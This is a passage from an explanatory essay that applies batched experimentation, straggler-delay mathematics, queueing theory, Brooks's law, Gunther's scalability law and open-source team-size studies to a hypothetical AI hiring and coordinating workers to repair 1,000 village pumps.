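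The two-round case shows why so few rounds are enough. In the first round, the AI tries both seals on 100 pumps and loses at most about 100 repairs. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so the AI then knows each seal's success rate to within roughly ten percentage points. If it still picks the wrong seal for the remaining 900 pumps, the two seals must be nearly equally good, so it loses at most about a tenth of a repair per pump. That is about 90 repairs, close to the first round's loss. A third round lets the AI start with a smaller test and commit most of the pumps only when it knows more.

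In general, *T* trials can be grouped into about log log *T* rounds and still come close to the guarantee for running them one at a time. With base-2 logarithms, that is 3 rounds for 256 trials, 4 for about 65,000 and 5 for about four billion.

That guarantee covers the worst case, in which the options are hard to tell apart. When one option is better by a clear, fixed margin, a player who learns from every trial loses much less, and a player who works in rounds needs more rounds to do as well, about log *T* / log log *T*. For a million trials, that is still only about five, ignoring constant factors. *Batched bandit problems* (2015), an earlier paper on choosing between two options, was motivated by clinical trials, where doctors often have far fewer rounds than log *T*.

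Real trial and error often breaks the theorem's conditions. The player has to know all the options at the start. Each option's odds must stay the same throughout, and one trial must not affect another. Every result must come back before the next round begins, so a seal that fails after two years would disrupt the schedule. Choosing between two seals may meet these conditions, but inventing a better seal does not, because the third design may not exist until somebody has seen how the second one failed.

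When each result reveals the next step, an AI can sometimes avoid working in sequence by trying every possibility at once. Suppose the 50 shopfronts, where each photograph shows which shop to visit next, are in a town with 2,000 shops. The AI could send 2,000 photographers at once and pick out the right 50 pictures afterwards. It would finish in one hour instead of 50, but pay for 2,000 hours of work instead of 50. This works only if the AI can list the possibilities and afford to try them all. Trammell gives an extreme case from AI research. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, which is far too many to store, let alone test.

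Trammell models research with this kind of limit. In his model, besides researchers and equipment, progress needs "parallelization technology", the tools and methods people use to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Whichever is scarcer limits progress. Existing tools therefore limit how much research effort anyone can use at once, but research can also produce better tools that raise this limit. Prefabrication was a tool of this kind for shipyards.

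If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of automated researchers, it never limits them. If it rises more slowly, progress may accelerate less, or settle at a faster but steady rate of growth. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than the ceiling in the past, and that hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

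## Waiting for the slowest person

So far, every visit in the pump plan has taken exactly one day. If visits vary in length, the permit application has to wait for the last of the 1,000 inspectors to report.

In a large group, even a small chance that each person is late can make the whole task likely to be late. *The Tail at Scale*, by Dean and Barroso, describes the same problem in Google's data centres, where one request may need answers from many servers. If each server is slow 1% of the time, a request that needs 100 servers is slow 63% of the time, because the chance that all 100 are fast is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%.

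### The expected time of the last finisher

Suppose a visit still takes one day on average, but its length follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long the visit has already lasted. Half the visits then take less than 0.7 days, and one in 20 takes more than three days.

With *n* people at work, the first finishes after 1/*n* days on average. The others are then in the same position as if they had just started, so the next one finishes 1/(*n* − 1) days later, and so on. The last person takes a whole extra day on average. Adding up the gaps gives

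expected time of the last finisher = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* days

The wait is 2.9 days for 10 people, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. For large groups, it is close to 0.58 plus the natural logarithm of *n*, so making the group ten times as large adds about 2.3 days.

With 1,000 workers, the two rounds of visits now take 15 days instead of 2, and the whole plan takes 57 days instead of 44. With 100 workers who each move on to another pump when they finish, the plan takes about 70 days instead of 62. Hiring the other 900 people now saves 13 days instead of 18.

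Extra people can also make a job slower. Suppose an AI divides ten days of translation equally among *n* translators, and the time each takes to open the message and start is again exponentially distributed with a mean of one day. The job then takes an average of 10/*n* days plus the sum above. Ten translators finish in 3.9 days and a hundred in 5.3, because the larger group saves 0.9 days of translation but adds 2.3 days of waiting for the last person to start.

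### How long people take to reply

The exponential distribution probably makes people look more reliable than they are. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) studied email records from a university and found that the probability of a waiting time τ falls roughly as 1/τ. At that rate, replies that take between ten and a hundred hours are as common as those that take between one and ten. Such distributions are called heavy-tailed because very long waits are much more common than in an exponential distribution.

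Barabási attributes the long waits to people doing their most important tasks first. In his model, a person keeps a short list of tasks, always does the most important one and then adds a new task of random importance. Most tasks get done almost at once, but an unimportant one can wait for a very long time because more important ones keep arriving. Even a list of two tasks produces this pattern. If the person picks tasks at random instead, the waits are exponentially distributed. If Barabási is right, even an easy errand for a stranger may wait because the person's other tasks matter more, and a higher fee might move it up the list.

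Letters show a similar pattern. Oliveira and Barabási (2005), in *Human Dynamics*, found that 63% of Charles Darwin's replies and 53% of Albert Einstein's took less than ten days, but some took months or years. Einstein began one reply, about thirteen months late, by explaining that he was working through a mountain of correspondence. Darwin answered only 32% of his letters and Einstein 24%. Formentin, Lovison and colleagues (2013), in *Hidden scaling patterns and universality in written communication*, found the same pattern in letters, emails and text messages once they measured each wait by the person's own activity instead of clock time.

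The exact shape of the curve is disputed. *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, by Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral, reanalysed Barabási's email data and found that two overlapping log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, fitted the waits much better. The peaks were at about an hour and about two days. The paper also pointed out that the records don't identify which emails were replies. *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"* argued that the two kinds of curve have the same leading behaviour and that only much longer records could settle the matter. A recent review, *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024), presents task priorities as one of several possible explanations, along with the influence of past activity and external factors. Both sides of the dispute agree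 that a few waits are far longer than the typical one, and this matters more to an AI waiting on a thousand people than the exact shape of the curve.

*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) has the largest set of measured reply times, from a study of about two million Yahoo Mail users. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, but a small number took so long that the mean was 1,157 minutes, or more than 19 hours. A log-normal curve with the same median and mean puts 91% of replies within a day, which agrees with the data. It also implies that the slowest of 1,000 replies would typically take more than three months, but this is only a rough guide because a fitted curve is least reliable at its far end.

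The reply times come from pairs of people who had each sent the other at least five replies, so strangers may take longer to answer. They also leave out messages that never got an answer. Kooti and colleagues also found that users with few incoming emails answered about 25% of them, while those who received about 100 a day answered fewer than 5%, though many of those messages were probably advertisements. The busier users replied faster when they did reply. An AI that writes to a busy person may therefore get a quick answer or none, and while it waits, it can't tell whether the reply is late or will never come.

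Suppose the visits in the pump plan follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, so that the chance of a visit lasting longer than *t* days is (*m*/*t*)^α, where *m* is the shortest possible visit and a smaller α, the tail index, means a heavier tail. *Efficient Straggler Replication in Large-scale Parallel Computing* (Wang, Joshi and Wornell, 2015) shows that the expected time of the last finisher then grows as a power of *n* instead of a logarithm. With a tail index of 2 and a minimum of half a day, the average visit still takes one day, and the median is almost the same as before. But the last of 1,000 inspectors takes about 28 days instead of 7.5, and the plan takes 98 days. The index of 2 is only an illustration, and Barabási's email curve has a much heavier tail over the range it covers.

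### Sending a second person or stopping early

An AI can reduce the wait by sending more than one person to each pump, or by going ahead without the last few results. The table gives the expected length of one round of 1,000 visits, with a worker for every visit.

| Method | Visits | Exponential delays | Heavy-tailed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for everyone | 1,000 | 7.5 days | 28 days |
| Send a second person to the last 50 pumps | 1,050 | 5.2 days | 4.8 days |
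| Send two people to every pump | 2,000 | 3.7 days | 3.4 days |
| Stop when 95% have finished | 1,000 | 3.0 days | 2.2 days |

With two people at every pump, the AI uses whichever result comes first. The faster of two exponentially distributed visit times averages half a day, which halves the wait for the last pump. If the AI does this in both rounds, the plan takes about 49 days instead of 57.

Sending two people to each pump doubles the labour cost if the AI pays for every visit in full. If it can call off the slower person at once and pay only for the time used, exponential delays add no cost, because two people work half a day each instead of one working a whole day. Wang and colleagues point out that this depends on the unrealistic assumption that a task can take almost no time. The AI has to pay twice for any fixed part of the visit, such as the journey. For Pareto delays, *Effective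 Straggler Mitigation* (2017) reports that duplicates can save time at no extra cost only if the tail index is below 1.5. With the index of 2 used here, two people per pump would use a third more paid time.

Duplicating only the late visits adds much less work than duplicating every visit. Google does this with what Dean and Barroso call hedged requests, which go to a second server only if the first has not answered after a short delay. In one test that collected 1,000 values from 100 servers, the time within which 99.9% of the attempts finished fell from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with only 2% more requests. For the pumps, a second visit to the last 50 adds at most 5% more visits and removes most of the wait when delays are heavy-tailed. It helps less when they are exponential, because fewer of the late visits are extremely late.

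Stopping once 95% of the reports are in is even faster and needs no extra people. Google's search engine sometimes answers without waiting for every server, because any one server has less than a one in 1,000 chance of holding the best result. But a missing inspection leaves a village without a repair. If the permit office accepts a second application, the 50 late pumps may be only four or five days behind the rest. If it doesn't, and the AI stops the repairs at 95% as well, about 100 villages are left without a working pump. The late pumps may also be the most remote or the most badly damaged, so the first 950 reports could make the district look in better condition than it is.

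In *CLAMShell* (2015), Haas, Wang and colleagues tested duplicate assignment with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In an earlier project there, the median task took four minutes, but the slowest tenth each took more than an hour, and the very slowest took up to 1,000 times as long as the median. The researchers had a pool of 15 workers label small photographs, five to a task. Any free worker received a copy of a task that someone else had not finished, and the first answer counted. Batches finished 2.5 to 5 times as fast and cost one to two times as much.

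More duplicates did not always help. With three workers for every task, even fast workers often had their tasks cancelled before they could finish. This frustrated them, and closing the old task took several seconds each time. Haas and colleagues recommend between 0.75 and 1 workers per task in a batch, so that copies go out only as people become free.

They also tried replacing workers who were consistently slow. This made medium-sized tasks 1.3 times as fast and complex ones 1.8 times as fast. It also cut their cost by 7% to 16%, because the work ended sooner and workers were paid less for waiting. An AI could use the same method with inspectors it hires repeatedly. Kooti and colleagues found that a person's usual reply time was the best single predictor of how soon they would answer.

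### Paying people to stand by

Part of any delay comes before the work begins. Suppose each pump visit takes half a day of work, after an exponentially distributed delay that averages half a day. The last of 1,000 inspectors then finishes after about 4.2 days. If every inspector could leave immediately, the whole round would take half a day.

*Crowds in Two Seconds* (Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues, 2011) tested how quickly people respond if they are paid to wait. Workers on Mechanical Turk accepted a task in advance and could do other things until an alert called them back to click on the verbs in a paragraph. In the first experiment, 280 workers completed 1,545 tasks, with maximum waits ranging from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. When the maximum was under ten minutes, roughly half responded within two seconds of the alert and three-quarters within three seconds.

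Longer waits worked less well. When the wait could last up to 30 minutes, the median response took more than ten seconds, and only 49% of the workers completed the task. In a second experiment, with 1,913 tasks and waits of up to ten minutes, a three-cent bonus for responding quickly raised the share who came back within two seconds from 25% to 61%. Keeping one person on standby cost about 30 cents an hour.

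A follow-up study, Bernstein, Karger and Miller (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out how many people to keep on standby. Each request takes one person from the pool, and the coordinator then recruits a replacement. If ρ is the average number of requests that arrive while it recruits one person, the chance that a request finds a pool of *c* people empty is

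(ρ^*c*/*c*!) / (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρ^*c*/*c*!)

Suppose the AI needs a driver every two days on average and takes a day to recruit a new one, so ρ is 0.5. If it keeps one driver on standby, nobody is available for a third of requests, but keeping three on standby reduces that to 1.3%.

Sharing one pool across districts requires fewer people. Ten districts with three drivers each would need 30 drivers, but a shared pool of 11 would be empty even less often. This works well for online tasks, but drivers can share the work only if they can reach any of the districts in time. The model also assumes that replacements are always available, and it needs to be adjusted for people who ignore the alert, as 10% to 20% of workers did in the earlier experiments.

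Bernstein, Karger and Miller also tested calling people back shortly before the work was ready. Fifty workers played 373 rounds of a game in which they had to click on a cartoon mole. Workers who had already returned when the mole appeared typically began to move the mouse half a second later, while those called only when the mole was ready began 1.36 seconds after the alert.

Early recall matters more for the pumps because standby would be expensive. The mechanics have nothing to do for the 40 days between the inspections and the repairs. Keeping 1,000 of them on standby throughout, at a tenth of their normal wage, would cost the same as 4,000 days of normal wages, four times the labour cost of the repairs. Paying that standby rate for only the last two days would cost the same as 200 days of normal wages, provided the AI can predict when the parts will arrive.

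### When a second person does not help

Sending two people to do the same task helps only if their delays have different causes. Dean and Barroso make this point about servers, and it applies equally to people. A flooded road would stop both inspectors on their way to the same village. A national holiday would delay all 1,000 visits, and sending another thousand people from the same country would not help.

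The work also has to be safe to do twice. Two inspectors can look at the same pump, but two mechanics may both take it apart or fit parts that don't match. Hedged requests also work best for reading data, because two servers that both change the same record can leave it inconsistent. The AI could wait to send the second mechanic until the first agrees to give up the job, but this won't work if the first doesn't answer messages.

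Some delays come from a person who has no substitute. In 1919, Einstein discouraged the mathematician Theodor Kaluza from publishing a paper on a five-dimensional theory of physics. Kaluza submitted it only after Einstein wrote two years later to say he had changed his mind. Another physicist might have answered sooner, but Kaluza was waiting for Einstein's approval. An AI has the same problem if only one official can sign the pump permit.

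## How coordination costs grow with the number of people

Second inspectors and standby drivers shorten the wait for the slowest person, but somebody has to brief them, pay them and answer their questions. Under a human manager, the pump plan's two-day briefing is too short for all of this.

### Brooks's law

In the 1960s Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for a family of IBM computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak. The system was late and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) blamed such failures partly on managers' planning in man-months, a man-month being the work one person does in a month. Twelve people for one month cost as much as one person for twelve, but they get as much done only if they can split the work without talking to each other. He thought this was possible when reaping wheat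 or picking cotton, but not even approximately possible when writing a large program.

Communication adds two kinds of work, training and coordination. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the aims and the plan, so training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Coordination grows faster if everyone's part must fit everyone else's, because a team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Meetings of three or more people add to this work.

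Brooks gives an example in which three programmers have four months for a job, or 12 person-months of work. They reach the first month's milestone only after two months. If only the first part was harder than expected, nine person-months of work remain and two months are left. That requires four and a half people, so the manager hires two more.

One of the experienced programmers spends the third month training the two newcomers, so three of the five people produce nothing and the other two complete two person-months of work. Seven person-months remain, with one month to go. The manager also has to divide the job into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. Brooks concludes that the program will be just as late as if the manager had hired nobody.

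Training time alone does not justify that conclusion. The original three people would have finished after five months, while five trained people with seven person-months of work left would finish after 4.4. For the hiring to gain nothing, redividing the work and doing the extra testing would have to take another three person-months, and the book gives no figure for either. Brooks himself calls his law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", an outrageous oversimplification. Researchers have since tested it on real projects.

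The law is specific to late projects because newcomers need time to make up for the time they take from others. In the example, the two newcomers take up one month of an experienced programmer's time and then add two person-months of work every month. With a year to go, they would probably be worth hiring.

The law also assumes that the parts of the project depend on each other. Suppose 100 inspectors are checking the pumps and 50 more join on the third day. The newcomers need a briefing, but nobody has to reinspect a pump because of them.

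Growing slowly also helps. In a note to the chapter, in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimates that a large project can take on 30% more people a year before growth strains the informal contacts the project depends on. At that rate, a team of 100 would need almost nine years to reach 1,000. An AI that wants to hire 900 strangers in a week should therefore look for work that doesn't need such contacts.

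Another remedy is to reduce the number of people who have to agree. Brooks liked a proposal by Harlan Mills to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which one person designs and writes the program with support from nine others, including an editor, a tester and two secretaries. If 200 people worked in 20 such teams, and only the lead programmers had to agree across teams, the leads would form 190 pairs, compared with 19,900 pairs if all 200 people worked as equal partners.

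### When everyone has to talk to everyone

The pair count applies only if each person's work affects everyone else's. In his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*, the sociologist James D. Thompson distinguished three ways that parts of an organization can depend on each other. The last column of the table shows how many contacts 100 people would need in each case.

| Kind of dependence | How the parts fit together | Contacts |
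|---|---|---|
| Pooled | The coordinator adds up separate results | 100 |
| Sequential | Each person hands work to the next | 99 |
| Reciprocal | Everyone adjusts to everyone else | 4,950 |

According to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), Thompson expected organizations to coordinate similar jobs through common rules. When work crosses departments, he expected them to use committees if the work is sequential and task forces or project groups if it is reciprocal. Rules take the least effort for a large group, because the coordinator can write one definition of a cracked valve and send it to ten inspectors or a thousand. *Coordination*, a 2017 encyclopedia entry, notes, though, that plans also take communication to set up and maintain.

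The 1,000 inspections are pooled work, because an inspector in one village doesn't need to know what another found 40 kilometres away. Inspecting and repairing a single pump are sequential, because the mechanic needs the inspector's report. If the mechanic disagrees with the report and asks for a second look, the two have to adjust to each other, but this still involves only one pair per pump.

Reciprocal work would be more of a problem if the pumps shared a network of pipes, so that a repair in one village changed the water pressure in the next. Even then, mechanics would have to talk only to their neighbours. If each had four neighbours, 1,000 mechanics would form 2,000 pairs, while the formula gives 499,500. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and a planner can often stay well below it, as the designers of the Liberty ships did by fixing the edges of the sections in advance.

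### How finely to divide the work

Coordination costs also depend on how narrow each person's job is. Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. Becker and Murphy (1992) argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that the limit is more often the cost of coordinating the specialists.

One of their examples is paediatricians. A paediatrician who treated a single disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors. Most paediatricians therefore treat most illnesses. Paediatricians specialise more in diseases that take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer.

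In the model, a team of *n* people divides a job's tasks equally. The benefit per member, *B*(*n*), rises with team size because each person has fewer tasks to learn and gets better at them. The coordination cost per member, *C*(*n*), also rises, because members of a larger team have more reason to shirk and more chances to hold out for a bigger share or mislead each other. Net output per member, *B*(*n*) − *C*(*n*), is highest when one more person would raise the benefit and the cost by the same amount.

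Suppose the benefit in a team of *n* people is the square root of *n* and the cost is 0.1 × *n*. Output per member then peaks at 2.5 in a team of 25. In a team of 100, the cost cancels the whole benefit, so the team produces nothing.

Becker and Murphy assume that a team wants the highest income per member. An AI in a hurry cares more about the team's total output, which keeps rising after output per member has started to fall. In the example, going from 25 people to 56 raises total output from 62.5 to about 105, while output per person falls from 2.5 to about 1.9. Beyond 56 people, total output falls too. The AI should therefore hire more people than an ordinary firm would.

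For the pumps, the AI could send one person to replace all the valves and another to replace all the handles. Each would become very quick at the job, but every village would need two visits, and somebody would have to arrange them. If each pump had its own mechanic, nobody would have to coordinate visits. Becker and Murphy add that coordination costs depend on whether people trust each other and whether the courts enforce contracts. This is a reason to expect fairly high costs among strangers who have just met online.

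### A formula in which extra people do harm

Under Amdahl's law, extra workers can become useless but never harmful. Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, added a term that allows for harm. He presented the result at a conference in 1993, according to Performance Dynamics' *How to Quantify Scalability*, and called it the universal scalability law. If one person's output is 1, the output of *n* people is

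*n* / (1 + *a*(*n* − 1) + *bn*(*n* − 1))

*A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) calls the two penalties contention and coherency. Contention, *a*, is the time workers lose waiting for something only one of them can use at a time, such as a manager or the only van. Coherency, *b*, is the time workers spend exchanging information in pairs so that they don't act on different versions of it. If *b* is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with a serial share of *a*. If *b* is greater than zero, output peaks at *n* = √((1 − *a*)/*b*) and then falls.

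The table shows what happens when *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.0001.

| People | Output with contention only | Output with both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 25.3 | 22.5 |
| 99 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| 200 | 40.2 | 22.3 |
| 400 | 44.5 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 8.3 |

With both penalties, output peaks at about 99 people, who together produce about 25 times as much as one person. A team of 400 produces less than a team of 50, and a team of 1,000 produces slightly less than a team of ten. The coherency penalty has little effect in a small team because *b* is 200 times smaller than *a*, but it outweighs everything else in a large one.

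The number of pairs grows with the square of the team size, *n*, but the delay grows roughly in proportion to *n*, because each person has *n* − 1 colleagues to talk to and many pairs can talk at the same time. If every pair among 1,000 workers needs one conversation of 0.02 days, or about ten minutes of an eight-hour day, each worker spends about 20 days in conversation. The total is almost 20,000 person-days, ten times the labour of all the inspections and repairs.

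Gunther derives the formula from an old puzzle about a factory with many machines and one repairman. Machines that break down queue for repair. If they all break down at once, the factory's average output follows Amdahl's law. To get the full formula, he assumes that each repair also takes some extra time for every other machine in the queue. Simultaneous breakdowns are the worst case, and spread-out breakdowns cause shorter queues. A manager whose workers telephone at different times of day should therefore lose less time than the formula predicts.

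The two penalties also depend on what people share. Neither arises when computers only read the same data, but both can arise when they update the same records. A thousand inspectors can read the same manual without getting in each other's way, but if they all book vans from one list, some will wait for the list and others will turn up for a van that someone else has already taken.

The evidence for the formula comes from machines. Wide Awake Developers (2018) notes that Amdahl argued from first principles, when few people were building multiprocessor computers, whereas Gunther measured the performance of many machines. Applying the formula to people is an analogy, which Gunther himself draws when he compares the delay from pairwise exchange to Brooks's law. *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* uses the formula to advise leaders to delegate and involve as few people as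 possible in each decision. The advice seems sensible, but the values of *a* and *b* in the table are invented, and a planner who has never measured a similar team can't know whether output will peak at 99 people or at 9,000.

### Combining reports in a tree

Organizations usually add layers of managers when there are too many contacts to handle. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Roy Radner worked out how much time this can save. He treated a manager as an information processor of limited capacity, and a good organization as one that needs few managers and causes little delay.

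Suppose that a manager can read one report in each period and add it to a running total. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe the fastest arrangement for *N* reports and *P* managers. Each manager first reads an equal share of the reports. Half the managers then pass their totals to the other half, who add them to their own. Half of those who remain pass on their totals in the same way, and so on until one manager has the answer. If *P* is a power of two and the reports divide evenly, this takes

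*N*/*P* + log₂ *P* periods

The first term is the time spent reading the original reports, and the second is how many times the managers have to halve their number. Unlike in an ordinary hierarchy, even the top manager reads some of the original reports, so nobody is idle at the start.

*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) works through the case of adding up four reports. One manager needs four periods. Two managers can finish in three by reading two reports each and then having one add the other's total. Adding more managers can't reduce this to two periods. After one period, a manager's total covers one report. In each later period, the number of reports it covers can at most double, when the manager adds a colleague's total that covers just as many. It therefore covers at most two reports after two periods and four after three.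 In general, *N* reports need at least 1 + log₂ *N* periods, however many managers there are.

For the pumps, suppose there are 1,024 reports, to keep the arithmetic simple, and each takes five minutes to read. One manager needs about 85 hours. Thirty-two managers in a tree need 37 five-minute periods, or about three hours, and 512 managers need 11 periods, or 55 minutes. Eleven periods is the minimum, so adding another 512 managers would save no time.

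The shape of the hierarchy also matters. Schulte and Grüner compare the tree with a flat organization in which every other manager reports directly to one boss. With 32 managers under the boss, the summary takes 64 periods, because the boss has to read 32 totals one after another. With 512, it takes 514 periods, or 43 hours, nearly all of it spent waiting for the boss. They also found that when managers sometimes make mistakes in choosing among many options, the fast tree is more likely than the flat organization to pick the best one.

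The tree works only if managers can combine reports in any grouping without changing the result. They can do this when counting broken valves or finding the most urgent repair. It is harder when working out why the valves keep breaking, because the first manager may leave the detail that explains it out of the report.

A second difficulty arises when conditions change quickly. A manager who reads a colleague's summary could have spent that time on newer information. Van Zandt and Radner give an example in which managers have to predict the total demand at many sales offices, and demand at each office drifts back towards its average. If no more than about 71% of any deviation carries over from one period to the next, each prediction should come from a single manager, even if extra managers cost nothing. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*,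 similarly found that when managers cost nothing, faster change calls for a smaller administration. Summaries that are a few hours old might do a lot of harm during a flood rescue, but they do little when the task is to track broken pumps, which usually stay broken.

Some economists have doubted that more managers could help at all. In 1934 Nicholas Kaldor argued that coordination means comparing each decision with all the others, so every decision must pass through "a single brain". In Van Zandt and Radner's model, that brain need not be overloaded, because other managers can do most of the reading. But combining what they have read still takes longer as the problem grows.

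### The pump plan with a human coordinator

Now suppose that a human manager runs the pump plan, instead of an AI that might be able to deal with many people at once. Besides the two-day briefing, the manager spends 0.02 days on each worker in turn, assigning villages and answering questions. If nobody can start until the manager has dealt with everyone, the plan takes

42 + 2,000/*n* + 0.02*n* days

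| Workers | Inspections and repairs | Manager's time | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 days | 0.2 days | 242 days |
| 100 | 20 days | 2 days | 64 days |
| 316 | 6.3 days | 6.3 days | 55 days |
| 500 | 4 days | 10 days | 56 days |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 20 days | 64 days |

The work finishes fastest with about 316 workers, the square root of 2,000/0.02. At that size, adding one more worker would shorten the visits by as much time as it would add to the manager's queue. A thousand workers take 64 days, the same as 100 workers.

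Any team of 200 to 500 people finishes in about 56 days or less, so the manager doesn't need exactly 316. (If each visit takes a whole day, the best number is 334, because then nobody has to visit more than three pumps in either round.) Misjudging the time each worker needs would matter more. At 0.1 days (48 minutes) per worker, the best team has only 141 people and the plan takes 70 days. At 0.002 days (about a minute), one worker per pump is again the best choice, and the plan takes 46 days.

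The formula also overestimates the time, because the workers don't have to wait for each other. If each inspector sets off as soon as the manager has briefed them, 50 leave every day, and the early ones can visit several pumps before the later ones start. The inspections then take just under seven days, compared with about ten if 316 people all wait for the last briefing. Only about 290 inspectors are needed, since anyone briefed later would find no pumps left to inspect. If the same people do the repairs, the plan takes about 53 days.

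Using foremen saves more time. Suppose the manager deals with 32 foremen, who then work in parallel, each dealing with about 31 workers. The manager's queue takes 0.64 days and each foreman's takes about 0.63, so 1,000 workers are ready after about 1.3 days instead of 20. The plan then takes a little over 45 days. A third layer, with ten people under each manager or foreman, would save less than another day.

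The manager could instead split the plan into ten separate projects, each with its own coordinator, 100 pumps and 100 workers. Each project would take 46 days. Economists have long argued similarly that a large firm need never be less efficient than several small ones, since it can always copy them. Van Zandt and Radner point out that this argument fails when one decision has to take account of everyone's information, because the small units then have to report to somebody. The ten projects therefore depend on an office that doesn't slow down, as does the plan with daily permit applications.

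Foremen also need a way to settle questions that the briefing did not cover. If 32 foremen had to agree among themselves on what counts as a cracked valve, there would be 496 pairs of foremen who had to agree. It would be quicker for one of them to ask the manager, who could then send the same answer to all 32.

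## What studies of team size have found

The pump plan uses invented figures for coordination time, such as the manager's 0.02 days per worker. Several researchers have measured how the output of real teams changes with team size. Much of this work is about software, because programmers leave a dated record of every change they make.

### Opposite results from open-source software

Open-source programmers work in public, and anyone may propose a change to the program. Each saved batch of changes is called a *commit*. In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 open-source projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of developers active in it.

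On average, the number of commits grew as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers went with about 2.5 times as many commits. The exponent varied a lot between projects. For the Apache web server it was about 1.5, or 2.8 times as many commits with twice as many developers.

Sornette and colleagues suggest two reasons why a group's total output can grow faster than its size. Developers may prompt each other to do more, for instance when one person fixes a mistake in another's commit or adds a feature that the commit made possible. The other reason is that a few developers make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If contributions are unequal enough, this produces faster growth even when the developers never communicate.

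To see how unequal contributions must be, suppose the share of developers who make more than *r* commits falls as 1/*r*^μ. When μ is below 1, the most productive person accounts for a sizeable part of the total output, which typically grows as *c*^(1/μ) for *c* people. For Apache, μ was about 0.92, so the exponent is 1.09 and doubling the number of people would multiply output by only 2.1. These estimates are rough, but unequal contributions probably explain only part of the Apache result. They would explain even less about pump repair, because no mechanic in the district can repair a hundred pumps in a day.

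Two years later, another team at the same university, ETH Zurich, reported the opposite. Led by Ingo Scholtes, the team analysed more than 580,000 commits by over 30,000 developers in 58 popular projects. According to a reply by Maillart and Sornette (2016), *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, the researchers counted anyone who had contributed to a project in the past 295 days as a member of its team, and measured output by the number of characters changed each week. Output per member fell so steeply that a team twice as large produced only about 10% more in total.

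Part of that fall came from members who had become inactive but still counted towards the team's size. Among developers active in a given week, output per person fell by about 22% each time the team doubled. That is a much smaller fall, but it still contradicts Sornette and colleagues, who found that output per person rose as teams grew.

### Why the two teams disagreed

Maillart and Sornette attributed the disagreement to the choice of projects. In their own sample, 134 of the 164 projects had fewer than 50 developers, whereas Scholtes's team had chosen only projects with at least 50. They concluded that their result holds when no more than 30 to 50 people are active at once, and that the other team's may hold for larger projects. This was narrower than the claim in the 2014 paper, which covered groups of up to a few hundred.

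Scholtes's team had instead blamed the way output was measured. Developers in large teams tend to save their work in smaller pieces to avoid conflicts with each other's changes, so the number of commits can rise without any more work being done. Scholtes's team also argued that *n* active developers must make at least *n* commits, so the count would have to grow at least as fast as the number of developers. Maillart and Sornette answered this argument with a counterexample in which 5 developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make only 86.

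Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, examined both explanations using projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Scholtes co-wrote the paper, so it was not a neutral assessment. Among active projects that met their basic criteria, almost 96,000 had two to four developers and only 28 had more than 871. A random sample would have contained hardly any large teams, so they took similar numbers of projects from most size ranges, 201 in all.

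They also measured output in eight ways, including commits, lines changed and changes in code complexity. Most of these measures had correlations above 0.9 with each other. The number of commits was less closely correlated with the others, at 0.7 to 0.8, but using it led to the same overall result. The choice of measure therefore probably mattered less than Scholtes's team had thought.

Gote and colleagues found that output per person fell as teams grew, on all eight measures. Among teams whose members edited the code of equally many colleagues and made an equal share of their edits to other people's code, doubling the team cut output per person by 22% to 30%. Without adjusting for these two factors, their figures imply a smaller fall of 13% to 21%. Developers also produced less when more of their edits were to other people's code, which fits the idea that the loss comes from people depending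 on each other's work.

The adjustment may also explain how a sample of small projects could lead to the opposite result. As a small project grows, each developer edits more colleagues' code, and developers who do this tend to produce more. An analyst who doesn't adjust for this may attribute the gain to team size.

But a better sample does not settle the dispute, because for most projects the answer depended on the method. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, ran each research team's method on the other's projects. If sampling were the main cause of the disagreement, each method should have produced the other team's result. Instead, with Sornette's method, output grew faster than team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. With Scholtes's method, it grew more slowly than team size in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects that Gut and Goldman could trace.

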